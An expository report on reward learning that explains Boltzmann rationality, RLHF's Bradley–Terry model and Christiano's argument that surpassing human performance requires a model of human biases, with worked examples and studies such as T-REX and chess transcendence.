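# Inferring human preferences for better-than-human performance: why it needs a model of human biases, and whether one can be had

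## How machines infer what people want from what they do

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from what they do. The evidence can be a recording of someone driving, the route they take through a town, or their choice between two chatbot answers. The result is a formal statement of the person's goal, which a machine can pursue for them.

Inverse reinforcement learning exists because goals are hard to write down. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging onto a motorway. An engineer might award a point for every action that narrows the difference in speed between the car and the traffic, and deduct a point for every action that widens it. This leaves out keeping a safe distance from the car ahead and not cutting in on the car behind, so the engineer has to add a term for each and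 tune the reward again. Recordings of people merging already contain this information, if a machine can extract it.

The recordings also contain people's mistakes, which are acceptable if the machine only has to copy human drivers. To drive better than they do, by their own standards, it needs some way to tell which parts of the recordings express what drivers want and which parts are errors.

### Rewards, policies and planners

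A slightly simplified example from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates most of the vocabulary. Alice goes out to find dinner. The shortest way to the vegetarian café in her neighbourhood goes past a doughnut shop. A *state* is a situation she can be in, such as standing at a particular street corner. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as turn left, carry on or go inside.

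A *reward function* represents what Alice wants by giving a number to each state or action. Dinner at the café might be worth 2 to her and dinner at the doughnut shop 1, in arbitrary units. The *value* of an action is its own reward plus the rewards it can be expected to lead to, so turning towards the café has value even though it earns no reward in itself. A *policy* describes what Alice does in every situation, including at corners she has never reached. If she is not consistent, the policy gives a probability for each action.

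The *planner* connects the two. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, define it as the algorithm that takes a reward function and a description of the surroundings and returns a policy. (Other papers call it a behavioural model.) Alice's planner includes everything that determines how she acts on what she wants, including how far ahead she looks, what she believes about opening hours and how well she resists the smell of frying. With a flawless planner, she would go to the café every night. In the example from Evans and colleagues, she sets out for the café by the shortest route, passes the doughnut shop and gives in. Her reward function still ranks the café first, so the mistake comes from her planner.

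### Running the planner backwards

Ordinary reinforcement learning is a search for a policy that maximises a given reward function. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is used to infer the reward function that would have produced observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) first stated the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the behaviour was optimal.

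In outline, the researcher picks a planner, proposes a candidate reward function, and runs the planner on it. If the policy that comes out matches what Alice did, the candidate stays in the running; if not, its credibility drops. Practical algorithms find cleverer ways to search, but they all need the planner as an ingredient, and the behaviour does not supply it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this point about IRL in general: nobody can get from a policy to a reward function without assuming something about how the one relates to the other. For real people, they add, a complete account of that relationship would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. So researchers make do with simple planners. (Even with the right planner, several reward functions usually fit the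 same behaviour, which is a separate problem.)

One reason for a machine to infer what Alice wants, rather than just copy what she does, is that surroundings change. If the council closes a street, a copied list of turns leads into the barrier, while a machine that has worked out that Alice wants to reach the café can plan another route. Arora and Doshi argue that even slight changes in the environment are likely to make a learned policy unusable, whereas the reward function can still be used, though it may need extending to cover new states. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". In the best-known early success, researchers recorded an expert pilot, inferred the pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight, and then used reinforcement learning on the inferred reward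 function to train a remote-controlled helicopter to perform advanced manoeuvres.

The more ambitious reason to infer a person's reward function is to outperform them. A perfect copy of Alice eats doughnuts whenever she does, but a machine that has her reward function can search for a policy that scores higher than hers, and book a table at the café. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2015 that this works only if the inference has separated her goals from her mistakes. Plenty of IRL work doesn't need to meet that condition. Skalse and Abate note that when the purpose is imitation, it hardly matters whether the inferred reward function is what the person really wanted, as long as it helps the machine copy them. It matters a great deal when the purpose is to find out what the person wants.

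### Boltzmann rationality

Perfect rationality is the simplest planner to run backwards, but it is brittle. If Alice strictly prefers the café, a perfect planner never takes her to the doughnut shop, so one stray doughnut rules out the correct reward function. Most researchers therefore assume something softer: people choose better options more often. *Boltzmann rationality* makes this exact. The probability that a person chooses option c is

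P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where r(c) is the reward of the option and the sum runs over everything the person could have chosen, c included. Where a choice leads on to further choices, the value of the action takes the place of its immediate reward. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability. (Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, which can mislead a reader who knows the physics, since a higher β here means less disorder.)

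If the café is worth 2 to Alice, her other option is worth 1, and β = 1, she picks the café with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 73%. With β = 3, the probability rises to 95%. It depends only on β and the gap between the rewards, so options worth 102 and 101 would give the same results. Because β multiplies the gap, a careless person with strong preferences can have the same choice probabilities as a careful person with mild ones. In practice, researchers fix either β or the scale of the rewards and estimate the other.

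The same model can be run backwards to infer preferences from choices. Suppose a program considers just two hypotheses, that the café is better by 1 or that the doughnut shop is better by 1, and starts with even odds. With β = 1, each visit to the café is 2.72 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, so Bayes's rule multiplies the odds in favour of the café by 2.72. Each visit to the doughnut shop divides them by the same amount. After seven evenings at the café and three at the doughnut shop, the odds are 2.72 to the fourth power, still about 55 to 1 in favour of the café despite the three lapses. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write out the same inference for any set of options and any number of candidate reward functions.

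Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann formula for a person who settles for good enough, so that their choices fall short of the best reward by some fixed amount on average. Of all the ways such a person might spread their choices, the formula gives the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that requires the fewest assumptions beyond that average. A bigger shortfall gives a lower β. An older derivation from economics, which *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses for its own setup, gives the same probabilities. In that derivation, the value of each option gets an independent random error, drawn from a skewed curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the person takes whichever option then looks best.

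The economists' version shows more clearly what sort of mistake the formula allows. Each option gets a fresh random error, and the errors favour neither option. Under this model, mistakes happen mostly when the options are close in value. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) defends the model on this ground, while granting that it misses some nuances of human decisions, and describes it as still the most common way to model human feedback.

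### The same assumption in chatbot training

People can recognise some behaviours that they can't demonstrate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody could easily demonstrate to it or specify with a reward function. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the robot to maximise it, collecting more comparisons as the robot improved. The robot learned to backflip with about an hour of human time.

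Replace the clips with two answers to the same prompt and this is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the training of a model against a reward function fitted to people's comparisons of its outputs. The fitting rests on one formula:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

The logistic formula for comparisons is the Boltzmann formula with two options. Dividing the top and bottom of exp(β · r(A)) / (exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))) by exp(β · r(A)) gives the logistic form. At β = 1, a rater who values one answer at 2 and the other at 1 prefers the better answer 73% of the time, as often as Alice picks the café. Jeon and colleagues treat demonstrations and comparisons as the same kind of choice, made from all the available courses of action when someone demonstrates a task and from the two clips on the screen when someone compares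 them.

Statisticians call the comparison formula the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Chess uses a similar formula to predict how often one player beats another from the gap in their Elo ratings. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most preference tuning of language models still uses Bradley–Terry models. In the textbook's example code, the reward model gives each answer a single score, and training minimises −log logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This expression has no β, which in effect sets β to 1 for every rater and every question.

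Christiano and colleagues made one adjustment to the formula: they assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers entirely at random, because people make some errors at a constant rate, however much better one clip is than the other. This correction is sensible, but it only adds more randomness to the model.

### Noise and systematic bias

Random errors average out as the data grow because they go in different directions. More data does not remove a *systematic bias*, which is a departure from the goal that recurs in the same direction.

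Suppose Alice ends up at the doughnut shop on seven evenings out of ten because she is always hungry when she passes it. The café is still worth 2 to her and the doughnuts 1, and she regrets most of those evenings the next morning. Given this record, the earlier program calculates odds of 55 to 1 that she prefers doughnuts. After a hundred evenings at the same rate, the odds pass 10¹⁷ to 1. Lowering β lowers the odds, but at any β above zero they still favour the shop she visits more often. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model might predict that person's behaviour very well and still be wrong about what they value.

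Psychologists have documented many biases of this kind. In hyperbolic discounting, people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days sometimes prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Shah and colleagues' paper gives the example of a graduate student who expects an article to take two weeks, starts it a month before the deadline and still misses the deadline. Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with physicians who settle on asthma and then discount later signs of heart failure.

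The graduate student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Anyone who knows about the planning fallacy will pick the first reading, but Shah and colleagues point out that noisy rationality gives no reason to prefer it, because it assumes that errors are random. Horter and colleagues make the same complaint about RLHF, where a fixed β treats every departure from a rater's real preferences as uniform noise.

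A large enough pool of raters might correct for their individual biases if those biases point in different directions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the case in which some raters are distressed and the distress shifts their judgements in a consistent way. The paper argues from the Bradley–Terry formula that such a shift can survive the pooling of labels and reach the trained model. Its parameter values are illustrative, so it shows that the effect is possible but not how large it is in practice.

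Researchers measure the harm from acting on a wrong inference by *regret*, which is how much less value a policy achieves than the best policy would, according to the true reward function. With the café worth 2 and the doughnut shop 1, Alice's habit has a regret of 0.7 per evening. If a machine concludes from her record that she prefers doughnuts and takes her to the doughnut shop every evening, its regret is 1 per evening.

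## Why doing better than people requires knowing their mistakes

The machine that takes Alice to the doughnut shop every evening predicts her behavior fairly well, since she goes there seven evenings in ten. But it wrongly treats what she usually does as what she wants. Christiano argued in his 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, that better predictions would not fix this.

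He called learning goals from behaviour a particularly promising angle on AI safety, partly because researchers could start building such systems straight away and see whether their ability to control AI was keeping up with their ability to build it. But he thought the approach rested on the optimistic assumption that researchers can model a person as an imperfect rational agent and then extract the values the person is imperfectly pursuing.

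### The mimicry argument

Christiano doesn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Many important uses of AI will require better decisions than the available human experts can make.
2. To make better decisions than people, a machine has to depart from what they would do in at least some situations.
3. A perfectly accurate model of people predicts exactly what they would do, mistakes included. A machine that acts on those predictions copies them.
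4. So any improvement has to come from discarding part of people's behaviour and keeping the rest.
5. Accuracy is no guide to which part to discard, because an accurate model reproduces the mistakes as faithfully as everything else. An error model is a guide, because it specifies how behaviour departs from the goal.

A machine that learns its goals from people's behaviour therefore needs a model of their mistakes to do better than they do. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" of inverse reinforcement learning, though most researchers had treated it as an afterthought.

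A machine can maximise an inferred reward function more thoroughly than any person could, but whether this lets IRL escape the third premise depends on the assumed planner. If the researcher assumes that people plan perfectly, the algorithm searches for a reward function under which everything they did was the best thing to do. When the machine maximises that function in the same surroundings, it does what they did, or something that scores no higher. Rohin Shah, the first author of the paper on learning human biases, explains the problem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. He wants AI systems that can tell people where they are wrong, and an algorithm that assumes people are always right can't produce one.

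Boltzmann rationality does better, because it already models human error. If Alice mostly goes to the café and her other evenings are random lapses, a machine that takes her to the café every time has improved on her. A slide for Shah, Gundotra and colleagues' talk *On the Feasibility of Learning Human Biases for Reward Inference* summarises Christiano's reply to noisy rationality as "Then you are limited to human performance". This is a little too strong, since removing random errors does improve on human performance. But if Alice gives in to the doughnuts on most evenings, the same model treats giving in as her preference and resisting as the mistake.

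### The easy goal inference problem

To test whether more data or faster computers would solve this problem, Christiano imagines a machine with unlimited data and computing power. In his *easy goal inference problem*, the machine has no algorithmic limitations and is given the complete human policy, a lookup table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Its task is to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

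These terms remove the usual difficulties of machine learning. With unlimited computation, the machine can try every candidate reward function. Because it has the person's whole policy, it doesn't have to predict how they would behave in new situations, and there is no sampling error. The answer can be approximate and take any sensible form. The remaining difficulty is separating what the person wants from what they get wrong, which Christiano thought was a wide-open problem.

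He set the problem up this way because he expected ordinary progress in AI to yield good predictions of human behaviour and good imitations of experts, whether or not anybody worked on safety. The lookup table is the end point of that progress, so researchers would have to supply separately whatever a machine with the table still lacks.

When Shah republished the essay in 2018, in a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, he added a note emphasizing that a machine can only learn goals that let it surpass people if it knows where people go wrong. He thought this would be very hard to find out "even with infinite data". He had in mind the data described in his introduction to the series, *What is ambitious value learning?*, which supposes that researchers can put a person in any simulated environment, with fake memories of their life so far, and watch what they do. This assumption sets aside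 practical problems such as acting on an estimate of the person's goals before it has settled, or relying on it in circumstances where it no longer holds.

Asking people what they want adds nothing to the lookup table, which already includes their answers, because a question is an observation and answering it is an action. The table might show that a person says on Monday that they should eat more salad, then orders cake on Tuesday and defends the decision. Both entries are accurate records of what the person did, but the table doesn't show which one reflects what they want.

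A commenter on Shah's introduction proposed a more careful version, in which the AI would first learn how people want their lives to go and then learn their values only from the lives they would prefer. Shah replied that this proposal also has an error model, which assumes that anything people do could be a mistake except what they say about how they want their lives to go. He thought this was better than most error models and might work, but it could still be wrong. For example, people say they want freedom from manipulation, when they might have been better off letting an AI argue with them about what they care about. The commenter agreed that they were almost certainly mistaken about how they wanted their own life to go. Shah replied that the inferred goals might still be close enough to give a great future. Asking people therefore means choosing an error model, possibly a good one, so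 the fifth premise still holds.

### Cake or salad

A machine with accurate data can still go wrong if it has no model of human error. Suppose a person picks cake over salad 70% of the time when they choose at the table, hungry, but only 20% of the time when they order a day ahead. A machine has observed equal numbers of both kinds of choice and will now order for them.

The simplest method is to pool all the choices and treat the variation as Boltzmann noise. Cake makes up 45% of the pooled choices. With β = 1, the value of cake minus the value of salad is ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.20, so the machine should always serve salad. One reason to distrust this answer is that the model predicts 45% cake in both situations, when the actual rates are 70% and 20%. Another is that the answer depends on how often the machine observed each situation. If three quarters of the recorded choices had come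 from hungry people at the table, cake would have made up 57.5% of the total and the machine would always serve cake.

A better planner has to treat the two situations differently. If choices are still Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, cake must seem better than salad by ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 at the table and worse by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 a day ahead. At least three planners can produce exactly these numbers.

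The first involves *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever happens immediately. *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998) analyses snack choices with the standard formula, in which immediate enjoyment counts in full and everything later is multiplied by a factor below 1. (The paper uses β for this factor, but this report uses b to distinguish it from the rationality parameter.) Let b be 0.5, and suppose eating the cake is 4.47 more enjoyable than eating the salad but does 7.24 more harm later, through worse health and regret. At the table, the enjoyment counts in full and the harm is halved, so cake seems better by 4.47 − 3.62 = 0.85. A day ahead, both are in the future and are halved, so cake seems worse by 1.39. Without the bias, cake is worse by 7.24 − 4.47 = 2.77, so the advance order was right and the machine should always serve salad.

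In the second, the person misjudges their later appetite. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), propose that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. In their formula,

predicted value = (1 − α) × true future value + α × value given current tastes,

where α = 0 means perfect foresight and α = 1 means expecting tomorrow's tastes to match today's. Suppose the person orders ahead when full, α is 0.5, and cake is better than salad by 0.85 to a hungry person but worse by 3.62 to a full one. At the table, the person is hungry and knows it, so cake seems better by 0.85. A day ahead, they average 0.85 and −3.62 and get −1.39. They will be hungry when they eat, so the choice at the table was right, and the machine should always serve cake.

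Under the third planner, the person makes no systematic mistakes. Their preferences change with their hunger, and a preference they form when full counts as much as one they form when hungry. The machine should therefore copy the person, sending the salad they order in advance and bringing the cake they ask for at the table. It could still treat their less frequent choices as noise and correct them. But if those choices are also real changes of taste, there is nothing to correct, and no machine can do better than copy the person perfectly.

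| Assumed planner | Cake at the table | Cake a day ahead | What the machine should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled noise | 45% | 45% | Always serve salad |
| Present bias | 70% | 20% | Always serve salad |
| Misjudged appetite | 70% | 20% | Always serve cake |
| Tastes that change with hunger | 70% | 20% | Copy the person |

Accuracy is enough to reject the pooled model, but the other three models are equally accurate and imply different policies. Acting on the wrong one can be worse for the person than leaving them alone. Suppose present bias is the correct explanation. The person picks cake 45% of the time, so they lose 0.45 × 2.77, or about 1.25 per meal, through their own choices. A machine that assumes misjudged appetite serves cake every time, so they lose 2.77 per meal. If misjudged appetite is the correct explanation instead, the person loses about 0.47 per meal when choosing for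 themselves and 0.85 with a machine that assumes present bias.

### What a real experiment adds

The example has only two data points, and its numbers were chosen to fit them. Any value of b between 0 and 1 can fit, given suitable values for the enjoyment and the cost. A richer set of observations would narrow down the values that fit.

Read and van Leeuwen did some of this in an experiment. They offered 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered in a week, with a choice between fruit and unhealthy options such as crisps and chocolate bars. When the researchers came back with the snacks, they let everyone choose again. They varied whether employees made each choice just after lunch or late in the afternoon. By the counts in their paper, about half the employees chose an unhealthy snack in advance and about 83% did on the spot. Roughly 70% of those who had first picked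 fruit switched to something unhealthy, while about 5% of those who had first picked something unhealthy switched to fruit.

The researchers varied hunger and delay separately, so their results are more informative than the cake example. Employees who made both choices at the same time of day had no change in appetite to misjudge, but they still switched to unhealthy snacks. This suggests that misjudged appetite isn't the whole explanation, though it does seem to be part of it. Among employees due to receive their snack when hungry, 78% of those who were also hungry at the first choice ordered something unhealthy, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. Loewenstein and colleagues count this as evidence for projection bias.

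So better data can eliminate some planners, but it is harder to see how it could show that an employee who swaps an apple for a Mars bar is making a mistake. Loewenstein and colleagues say the results fit their theory exactly, provided that one treats the advance choices of people whose hunger would be the same at delivery as showing their true preferences. Read and van Leeuwen ask how much of the gap comes from failing to predict one's desires and how much from trying to impose one's "better judgment" on a future self. They compare their participants to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette, which is apt only if the earlier choice of fruit was the right one. One could also argue that people order fruit because they like to think of themselves as fruit eaters, and that they find out what they want when the snacks arrive.

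In an interview with Davey (2018), *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Owain Evans gave a harder case than his paper's story of the café and the doughnut shop. Someone has promised to clean the house, gets a last-minute invitation to a party and can't resist. "Is this a bias, or your value of living for the moment?" Evans thought it was generally difficult or even impossible to tell which actions come from values and which from biases. Some formal results support this view. For example, *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that for one simple kind of fixed bias, a biased user and an unbiased user in a different environment can behave identically.

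### Where a simple error model is enough

Christiano concedes that IRL can work in sufficiently narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He thinks it can work for driving from A to B, but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies.

Driving is an easier case than city planning because competent drivers mostly get where they are going, many of their errors are small deviations from a sensible path, and nobody disputes that hitting a lamp post was a mistake. A city planner's decisions have effects over decades, and no one sees how the rejected plan would have turned out. If planners consistently underestimate how long construction takes, or how much traffic a new road will attract, a machine that models human error as simple noise will treat the error as something planners want.

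The difficulty can't depend only on the size of the domain, though, because it arises even in a choice as narrow as cake or salad. Christiano says that a person making simple decisions in a toy universe would still leave "a very tough problem". The difficulty seems to depend on whether people make systematic mistakes in the domain, and on how far the machine is supposed to improve on human performance.

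Christiano draws a related distinction in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. At the ambitious end, an AI learns someone's preferences over very long-term outcomes, so that it could go on pursuing their goals after their death. At the narrow end, it learns their current, smaller goals, such as scheduling an appointment. A scheduling assistant is useful if it does about as well as its owner would have, so the mimicry argument doesn't count against it. The argument applies when the AI is supposed to overrule people's own plans because it knows better what they want. Even where the aim is to surpass people, though, the argument needs care, because some methods beat the people they learn from, at least on some tasks, without a detailed account of human bias.

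### Whether mistakes are easier to model than behaviour

Christiano also doubts that a model of human imperfections would be easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. This claim is independent of the mimicry argument.

Christiano argues, in part, that people's decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, not from a rational agent with some noise added. Listing people's mistakes requires some standard of correct behaviour, and he sees no clear answer to what a perfect human would do. The most likely principled answer to the question of what the brain is optimising is something like reproductive success. By that standard, using contraception would usually be an error, and nobody wants an error model based on that standard. He suspects that enough progress in cognitive science would show that the question wasn't well defined.

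He also argues that the usual techniques of machine learning can't solve this problem. To learn a model from data, a program needs a way to score models. The standard score is accuracy, but the three planners that fit the cake data would all score the same.

The second claim looks plausible in terms of planners and reward functions, at least for a complete model of human imperfections. A person's planner and reward function together determine their policy, so anyone who had written down both would have a complete model of the person's behaviour. They would also be able to tell the person's goals from their mistakes, which isn't necessary for predicting behaviour.

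But a machine may not need a complete model. Psychologists have described many biases, and some, such as present bias and projection bias, can each be modeled with a single extra parameter. Evans told Davey that IRL could make progress on systematic, predictable patterns such as these reversals between advance plans and later choices, though he was pessimistic about the general case. If a dozen such patterns accounted for most of the harm people do to their own goals, an adequate error model could be far simpler than a model of everything people do.

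But the list may keep growing. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names half a dozen documented biases that could distort people's ratings of AI outputs, including tendencies to agree and to favour whatever matches one's own beliefs. It warns that new ones may become relevant as AI improves and rating gets harder, and it describes learning a model of the relevant biases as "an ambitious approach". Christiano gave his second claim as a judgement, without a proof or an experiment. Testing it means finding out how much of human error a model must capture before a machine can safely act on it, and whether writing or learning such a model takes less effort than modelling human behaviour as a whole.

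## When a machine can surpass people without a model of their biases

Some machines already outperform the people they learned from, although nobody gave them an explicit model of human bias. Some pool many people's judgements, some learn from people's rankings of poor attempts, and some pursue a goal that a computer can check. The first two kinds do contain a model of human error, usually a single unstated assumption. A method that really had no such model would contradict Christiano's claim that doing better than people requires one.

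### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose five engineers inspect a bridge and judge whether it is safe. Each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are, which happens with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

(There are ten ways to pick three engineers out of five, and five ways to pick four.) A machine that follows the majority is right 84% of the time, which is more often than any of the engineers it learned from. With a hundred and one engineers, the majority would almost never be wrong.

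This is the Condorcet jury theorem. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's original assumptions: the judges are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they judge independently, and they choose between exactly two options. The machine doesn't need a description of the engineers' particular mistakes, but it still relies on a simple error model, which is that the mistakes are unrelated and rarer than the right answers.

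Now suppose the engineers all learned from the same out-of-date textbook, and on this type of bridge each is right only 30% of the time. The same formula gives the majority a 16% chance of being right. The machine would do better to follow any one engineer, and adding more engineers makes the majority even less likely to be right. Alice likewise gets to the café three evenings in ten, so a machine that took a majority vote of five of her evenings would pick the café 16% of the time.

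More often, a group shares a bias on only some questions. Suppose each engineer is right 80% of the time on four fifths of bridges and 30% of the time on the rest. Each engineer's average is still 70%, but a majority of five is right 79% of the time instead of 84%, and with a very large group the figure approaches 80% instead of 100%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, as the group grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the share of situations in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right.

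Weaker correlations still make extra votes less useful. According to a formula in the same paper, the vote shares of n people whose votes have correlation γ vary as much as those of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, the vote shares of a thousand people vary about as much as those of ten independent voters.

Recent measurements of this effect come from panels of language models, which developers now often use as judges in place of people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models that were each right about 68% of the time reached 72% by majority vote, but would have reached about 94% if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between the judges was 0.39, which the formula above converts to 2.2 independent votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on about one question in eleven. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian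 Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time. The models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Language models may well share more errors with one another than people do, since they learn from much the same text. But people can also share a strong temptation. Most of the employees in Read and van Leeuwen's experiment chose an unhealthy snack when it was in front of them. If that was a mistake, asking more employees in the same situation would not have corrected it.

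### A chess model that beat its teachers

Voting can also happen inside a single model that has only learned to imitate. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines transcendence as a model earning a higher average reward than any of the experts who produced its training data.

They first prove that, in their setting, accurate imitation can't outperform the best expert. Their model learns from many experts, each equally likely to have answered any given question. A perfect imitator gives each answer as often as the group does, so its average reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which can't be higher than the best expert's. This is a mathematical version of Christiano's point about copying.

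The improvement comes from changing how the model picks its answers. Language models have a setting called *temperature*, and lowering it has much the same effect as raising β in the Boltzmann formula. At a temperature of 1, the model gives each answer as often as it predicts the experts would. Near 0, it always gives the answer it predicts would be most common, which amounts to a majority vote of the experts. If 40% of players would take the queen and the rest would be spread over a dozen other moves, the model takes the queen every time.

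Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They took about a billion games from lichess.org, a free chess server, and trained models to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models were given no information about the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model trained only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500, on a scale similar to Elo. The researchers then rated the models by playing them against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at several difficulty levels.

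At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the 1000 model's chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly play sensible moves and occasionally blunder, and different players make different blunders.

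The model capped at 1500 didn't surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training data had too little variety, and they found that players in this data did vary less in their choice of moves in common positions. Their explanation is that weak players play roughly like a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but removing the random errors from 1500-rated play would not raise it to 2000. If that's right, 1500-rated players are held back mostly by weaknesses they share, which a vote can't remove.

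Zhang and colleagues make the error model explicit in one of their proofs, where a single expert plays a random move with some fixed probability and the best move the rest of the time. Christiano and colleagues assumed much the same about the people who compared their video clips. Zhang and colleagues say their result offers no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could devise.

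### When the experts know different things

In a follow-up, the same group studied other ways a model can outperform its teachers. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places, gave simulated experts a mixture of true and false beliefs about it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

With 100 experts who were each correct on only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Each false belief replaced the truth with another name of the same kind, chosen separately for each expert, so the right answer got about 20 votes out of 100 and the other 80 were scattered over many wrong answers. If there had been only two possible answers, the majority of such experts would almost always have been wrong. People can therefore be wrong most of the time and still be a good source, if they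 are wrong in different ways.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the real world are rarely so independent, because non-experts often share misconceptions. They show that a model can still do better than any one expert if people write more about what they know than about what they don't. In the case of two experts, a and b, the condition is that

(a's reward − b's reward) × (a's share of the writing − b's share of the writing)

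is positive when averaged over all questions. For example, if lawyers write most of the text about contracts, a model that imitates the text about contracts will mostly imitate lawyers. In the simulations, the model reached near-perfect accuracy with enough experts who kept to their own subjects, even when each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

This needs a different error model, in which people speak up more when they are competent. That assumption is plausible for contract law, but less so for diets or child-rearing, where many people write confidently without expertise. Abreu and colleagues don't claim that real text meets this condition.

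They also tested questions that none of the experts could answer. One expert might know where someone was born and another might know who runs that town, but neither knows both facts. The model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got over 60% right. This is more impressive than removing noise, since the answers appear nowhere in the data. It also relies on the paper's strongest assumption about error, because the researchers had the experts write nothing false in this experiment.

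### Learning from rankings of poor attempts

People can often tell which of two attempts at a task is better even when they couldn't do the task well themselves. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method that relies on this ability. T-REX starts with a handful of demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, which may all be poor. It takes clips from them and fits a reward function that gives higher rewards to clips from higher-ranked demonstrations, using the same Bradley–Terry formula as chatbot training. A reinforcement learning program then searches for the policy that gets the most reward.

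A machine that learns from ranked attempts can outperform the person who made them. Suppose a novice driver crashes after 100 metres, then after 200, then after 300, and someone ranks the longer attempts higher. A reward for distance explains the ranking, and a machine that maximises it will try to finish the course, which the novice never did. Inverse reinforcement learning that assumes the novice drives well would instead look for a reward function that made crashing at 300 metres sensible.

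In their main test, Brown and colleagues used twelve demonstrations for each of eight Atari games and hid the score from the program. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled that demonstration's score in four. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX averaged 221. In Hero, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored 0.

These demonstrations came from partly trained game-playing programs, and the rankings came from the true scores, so no human error was involved. When novice human players gave the demonstrations and the rankings still came from the true scores, T-REX beat the best human demonstration in three of five games. When crowd workers ranked the original demonstrations, it beat the demonstrator in five of eight games, although the workers ranked only 63% to 88% of pairs correctly. The workers had read a short description of each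 game's goal, so this tested whether they could recognise good play, not whether they knew what they wanted.

Learning from rankings assumes that people judge attempts more reliably than they make them, and that their errors in judging are random. On a simulated hopping robot, T-REX coped with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order when neighbouring demonstrations in the ranking were swapped at random. That doesn't test what happens when people consistently prefer the wrong thing. If the rankers liked drivers who took corners fast, the learned reward would favour speed in corners, and the machine would corner faster than any driver in the demonstrations.

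The extrapolation can also go wrong even when the rankers make no mistakes. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. In Q*bert, the learned reward matched the true score poorly beyond the range of the demonstrations. T-REX still scored 32,346, against 800 for the best demonstration, because it found a way to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board. A good result therefore doesn't prove that the method inferred the right goal.

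Brown and colleagues also tried doing without human rankings. They ranked a learning program's attempts by when it made them, assuming that later attempts were better. This worked about as well as true rankings on most of their simulated robots. The assumption amounts to an error model in which the learner improves with practice. That suits a program learning to run, but not a person slowly acquiring a bad habit.

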